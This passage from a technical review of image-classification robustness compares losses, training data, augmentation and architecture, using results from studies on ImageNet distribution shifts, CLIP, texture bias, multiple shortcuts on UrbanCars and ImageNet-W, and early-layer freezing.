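"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet networks, including 86 that researchers had built to be robust through adversarial training, special augmentation or changes of architecture. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet very closely, and almost none of the 86 did better than predicted. Networks trained on far more data sometimes did, but not by much. One network that also learned from 300 million images collected by Google dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of 8.6, while another trained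 on those images did slightly worse than predicted.

Adversarial training did help on some other shifts. In one test, a network had to classify all of a group of neighbouring video frames correctly. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the trend, so they were steadier than expected from their ordinary accuracy. However, like Loss B in the example, the ResNet-50 versions were less accurate on this test than ResNet-50 with standard training, by 8.5 points. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network was both 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

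Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. This weakens any argument that uses improved accuracy under attack to show that a loss has fixed shortcut learning. However, the collection included no networks trained with group DRO, because Taori and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet.

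### The same pictures with a different loss

Accuracy drops by about 12 points on ImageNet-V2 for most ImageNet networks, but the original CLIP models broke this trend with a drop of about 6. CLIP's training loss was an obvious possible cause because it is unusual in matching pictures with captions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the loss and four other possible causes, which were the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, and the text prompts that CLIP uses to name classes.

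The main experiment in "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" used 463,622 ImageNet training photographs whose original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions had been recovered. One ResNet-50 was trained to match each photograph with its text, and another to predict its class label. On the distribution-shift tests, both models followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP models.

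That comparison changes the labels as well as the loss, since a caption contains more than a class name. Another version comes closer to changing only the loss by replacing every caption with a template such as "A photo of a payphone", which gives CLIP's loss the same information as a class label. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 50.5% with CLIP's loss and 48.7% with a classification loss. A network trained on all of ImageNet with templates again behaved like an ordinary classifier under distribution shift.

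Changing the training images had a much larger effect. Fang and colleagues took about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures and first trained a network to match altered copies of each picture, without using any text. They then trained it further with cross-entropy on the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more of it than networks trained on ImageNet.

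Finally, they examined networks trained on ImageNet images with several contrastive or related losses, including SimCLR's. These networks had little or no effective robustness, so training on ImageNet with a loss that arranges features by similarity does not seem to be enough to produce it.

Most of these networks were not very accurate, which weakens the result. The one trained on Flickr text classified only 31.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Applying the result to a good classifier means assuming that the trend continues at higher accuracies.

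### Captions and data budgets

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, question that assumption. They searched each image's caption for class names, used any match as the label, and trained ResNet-50 networks on these labels with cross-entropy. They then compared these networks with ones trained on the same collections using CLIP's loss. The cross-entropy networks were sometimes more robust when trained on two collections of web images, but always less robust when trained on the Flickr collection.

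To reach higher accuracies, the team built training sets for 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows ordinary accuracy and the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -R and -A, limited to those classes.

| Training images | Cross-entropy, ordinary | Cross-entropy, shifted | CLIP's loss, ordinary | CLIP's loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124,000 labelled ImageNet-style photographs | 80.1% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 21.7% |
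| The same, plus 589,000 images from two other collections | 83.3% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| The same 124,000, plus about 4 million Flickr images, mostly of other classes | 55.3% | 17.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Either loss can perform better. Cross-entropy did well with fairly clean labels for the classes in the test, and badly when most of the added images belonged to other classes and had labels guessed from captions. CLIP's loss made better use of those images. The loss mattered here because it affected which kinds of labels a model could learn from. The table does not measure effective robustness, because the ordinary accuracies differ so much.

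In the second row, the extra images raised the cross-entropy network's ordinary accuracy by 3 points and its shifted accuracy by 21. Part of the reason may be that web collections already contain drawings and product pictures, so test sketches no longer differ much from the training images.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) extended this work and varied one factor at a time. A ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on 2.4 million images was about as robust on the 100 classes as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. The researchers chose the smaller set's images for the classes in the test, which gave it an advantage over CLIP's broader training data. Still, an engineer who knows the classes in advance can also choose images for them.

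Another comparison used two training sets of roughly equal size. Trained on the standard ImageNet set, ResNet-50 scored 95.6% on ordinary pictures of the 100 classes and 50.5% on the shifted ones. Trained on a mixture of sources, it scored 90.8% and 65.5%. The network and the loss were the same, so the 15-point gain on the shifted pictures came from the choice of images and their labels.

### Small gains on corrupted pictures

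*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) directly compares cross-entropy with supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images in the same class, on ImageNet-C. It reports the mean corruption error, which averages the error over all the corruptions and is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. A relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds, which partly corrects for differences in accuracy on uncorrupted images.

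| Network and loss | Ordinary accuracy | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 77.6% | 68.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 67.2 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-200, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 52.4 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-200, supervised contrastive | 81.4% | 50.6 | 66.5 |

The new loss lowered corruption error slightly in both networks, and the relative scores suggest that higher ordinary accuracy does not explain all of the improvement. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-200 and changing the augmentation recipe lowered corruption error by about 16 points, roughly nine to twelve times as much as the new loss did.

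Even the small effect may not be due entirely to the loss formula. The contrastive networks were trained on two altered copies of every picture in each batch, and they worked best with different optimisers from the cross-entropy networks. Khosla and colleagues tried training the cross-entropy networks with twice the batch size or for up to 1,400 passes through the data, but ordinary accuracy did not improve. These checks make the gain in ordinary accuracy more convincing, but they are less informative about accuracy on corrupted images.

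The advantage also disappeared when the networks were trained further on 12 other image datasets. The ResNet-50 first trained with the contrastive loss averaged 84.3%, compared with 84.7% for cross-entropy.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that many alternatives to plain cross-entropy raised ImageNet accuracy by a statistically significant amount. But when they kept the features fixed and trained a new classifier on them for another task, the features from these losses did substantially worse than those from cross-entropy. When they trained the whole network on the new task, the choice of loss made little difference.

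The losses differed mainly in their effect on the last few layers. Those that separated the classes more widely gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, but their features were less useful for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues suggest a trade-off, because a network that discards everything irrelevant to the ImageNet classes also discards information that may be useful for another task.

This makes it risky to treat well-separated classes as a sign of better features. It also fits the finding that retraining only the last layer can recover much of the benefit of specialised losses on Waterbirds. A loss that mostly changes the final layers is unlikely to change which edges, colours and textures the earlier layers detect.

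### Objectives and augmentation as causes of texture bias

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared several possible reasons why networks classify the cat-and-elephant pictures by texture. They first trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, some to classify by shape and others by texture. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. Convolutional networks can therefore use shape, but something about training on ImageNet leads them to rely on texture instead.

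They compared ordinary classification with training objectives that need no class labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. They then kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained new final layers. Some objectives reduced the preference for texture and others increased it, but the effects were small, as were those of architecture. The network chose texture more often than shape with every combination of objective and architecture.

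Augmentation had a much larger effect. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as the researchers added one change after another, all with the usual loss.

| Augmentation | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Plus colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Plus blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
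| Plus larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Plus stronger augmentation and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Later work has cast doubt on the shape bias score, as an earlier section explained, so the last column is more useful. Colour distortion alone raised accuracy on sketches by almost six points without lowering ordinary accuracy. After that, shape bias kept rising but accuracy on sketches barely changed, so a higher score does not guarantee better recognition of drawings.

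Random crops may encourage classifiers to rely on texture, because a small crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. The experiments support this. Replacing random crops with centre crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but also lowered ImageNet accuracy by six points. Burgert and colleagues tested a modern training recipe that greatly reduced the dependence on local shape, and this recipe also changed the augmentation.

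### Losses built for unfamiliar data

Domain generalisation is a more natural setting than ImageNet for losses that compare environments, such as IRM. Researchers train a network on pictures from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on a source it has never seen. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite for this problem called DomainBed. Taori and colleagues report its main result, that standard training did as well as or better than the eight specialised algorithms in the comparison.

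DomainBed changed what counts as a fair baseline. When an algorithm beats a carelessly tuned cross-entropy network, the gain may come only from better tuning, as seems to have happened in part with spectral decoupling on CelebA. The more recent comparisons on NICO and NICO++, described earlier, have not produced a clear winner either.

These results do not rule out that the specialised losses can work, because the losses need suitably varied environments and a mixture of photographs and paintings may not provide them.

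### When reducing one shortcut strengthens another

Most tests of shortcut learning contain only one shortcut, although ordinary photographs contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on a city or country background, next to a city object such as a fire hydrant or a country object such as a cow. Each cue matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the other, so neither cue matches in only 20 of the 8,000 training images.

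The table gives average accuracy, weighted as in training, and how many points lower accuracy was when one or both cues were misleading.

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 1 pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
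| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 2 passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO reduced reliance on whichever cue had labels but more than doubled the harm from the other cue. This is to be expected, because the loss uses only the labelled groups. If the background stops being useful, the network can still predict the class from the cow next to the truck, and the loss does not penalize it for doing so. An engineer who tested only the background cue would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

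*Just Train Twice* behaved similarly, and Li and colleagues explained why by tracking a network during ordinary training. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 83% of balanced validation images and the other object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore mainly reflect reliance on the background early on, and on the other object a little later. A method that infers the groups from those mistakes corrects for one cue or the other, depending on when the mistakes are collected.

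Spectral decoupling did not have this problem. It nearly halved the drop when both cues were misleading, although it did almost nothing to reduce the drop when only the background was misleading. This is evidence for limiting margins, since training with the penalty used no shortcut labels. However, Li and colleagues did use group labels on the validation images to decide when to stop training each network.

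Li and colleagues then looked for multiple shortcuts in ImageNet itself and found one that researchers had not put there. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently because box factories put their names on their product photographs. No carton in the validation set has one. Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation picture. The new text is different from the factories', so a network that responds to it has learned to detect the presence of a watermark rather than particular words.

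Adding a watermark to the test images cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on images of cartons by 40 points. Across all the networks tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The CLIP models lost only 4 to 5 points, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16. At least one collection of web images used to train such models also contains cartons with watermarks, so the additional data also contained the shortcut.

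The watermark allows a rare test of whether gains on planted shortcuts carry over to shortcuts that were not planted. Li and colleagues kept a ResNet-50's features fixed and trained a new last layer on ImageNet with each of several methods. The table shows how many points the watermark lowered accuracy and raised it for cartons, and how many points a misleading background lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9.

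| Last layer trained with | ImageNet accuracy | Fall with watermark | Rise for cartons | Drop from misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 76.4% | 26.0 | 30 | 5.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 76.4% | 26.2 | 36 | 5.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.3% | 26.4 | 32 | 5.6 |
| Augmentation with watermarks | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |

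Spectral decoupling gave no benefit here, although it had cut the combined drop on UrbanCars by 33 points. The other two methods did no better. Only augmentation with watermarks made a large difference, and it requires knowing about the watermark.

Li and colleagues read these results as further evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens others. The ImageNet evidence for this is weak. The validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so the difference between a 30-point rise and a 36-point rise is three photographs. The changes in the background column are all smaller than one point. The effect on UrbanCars is far too large to dismiss this way, but it may depend on the dataset having two cues of almost equal strength.

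The failure of spectral decoupling on ImageNet is also less conclusive than it looks, because the penalty could change only the last layer and may behave differently with 1,000 classes than with the two it was tuned for. None of the trials described so far trained a whole ImageNet network with spectral decoupling or with the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues, so the gains from these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA remain untested on natural images at ImageNet's scale.

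### Robustness that appears early and fades

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that changing the loss formula may be the wrong way to improve some kinds of robustness. The study compared a network's features for clean images with its features for corrupted copies of them. In the first few layers, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and then gradually diverged. Deeper layers showed no such decline in similarity.

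Two methods keep the first layers close to their early state. One freezes these layers soon after training begins and lets the rest of the network continue. The other trains normally for a while, resets the first layers to an earlier version, and then lets them change only very slowly. Both leave the cross-entropy loss, the images and the architecture unchanged. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with standard training had an accuracy of 39.2%. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and resetting to 43.1%.

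The gains depended heavily on the architecture. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the average corruption error fell by about 11 points for a wide ResNet-50 and by less than 2 for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. However, in networks that already used label smoothing, both methods lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by about two points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that standard training first produces robust early layers and then makes them less robust. One of their checks makes this explanation less certain. They froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different times, from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and freezing earlier gave, if anything, slightly better robustness. If epoch 0 means before any training, the layers frozen then kept their random starting weights and had learned nothing worth preserving. The benefit of freezing may instead come from preventing the early layers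 from fitting fine detail.

Either way, the result changed by up to four points with the same loss. That is a larger change than supervised contrastive loss produced on a similar test, although the two studies used different scales and training recipes. The result concerns noise, blur and similar damage, and Yang and colleagues say changes of scene or context may need a different approach.

Their experiments also include one of the few results for a margin-limiting loss, label smoothing, on a whole ImageNet network. ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had a corruption error of 75.2 on ImageNet-C. The error was 76.4 with dropout, which randomly switches off some features during training, and 71.7 with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several altered copies of each picture. Any benefit from label smoothing seems smaller than the benefit from a good choice of augmentation. These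 numbers do not show which cues the networks used.

### What the comparisons leave mixed together

Comparing public models can give the opposite result to a controlled experiment. Feuer and colleagues (2023) examined over 650 public networks and found that 60 of the 100 most robust were vision transformers. But when they trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on the same images, the ResNet was more robust with every training set of up to about 2.4 million images. Trained on the mixture of sources described above, the ResNet averaged 65.5% accuracy under distribution shift, against 46.4% for the transformer. The transformer matched the ResNet only with a training set about five times larger, at 54.3% against 53.8%. Public transformers tend to be newer, and many are larger and have been trained on more data, so their lead cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

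The same study suggests that data is not all that matters. Among networks trained on ImageNet alone, a recent transformer called VOLO scored 55% on sketches, averaged over three sets of classes, while VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scored 25%. Feuer and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, though several years of better training recipes probably contributed too. Whatever the cause, the single trend line of 2020 no longer describes every ImageNet network, so researchers who measure effective robustness against it can credit a new loss with an improvement that came from a newer network.

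Comparisons of losses have a similar problem, because changing the loss often changes the data or the training procedure too. CLIP's loss can use whole captions, but cross-entropy needs class labels, and producing those labels from captions discards most of the images. Supervised contrastive loss is used with extra copies of each image and a different optimiser. The template experiment by Fang and colleagues avoids most of these differences, and robustness was almost the same with CLIP's loss as with cross-entropy. However, it compared only those two losses, and neither was designed to prevent shortcuts.

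Even a perfectly controlled gain on these test sets would not show which weakness had been reduced. A network might score higher on ObjectNet because it relies less on backgrounds such as kitchens and desks, because it is better at recognizing chairs lying on their sides, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the more specific tests from earlier sections, such as swapped backgrounds and searches over rotations, on ImageNet networks that differ only in their loss.
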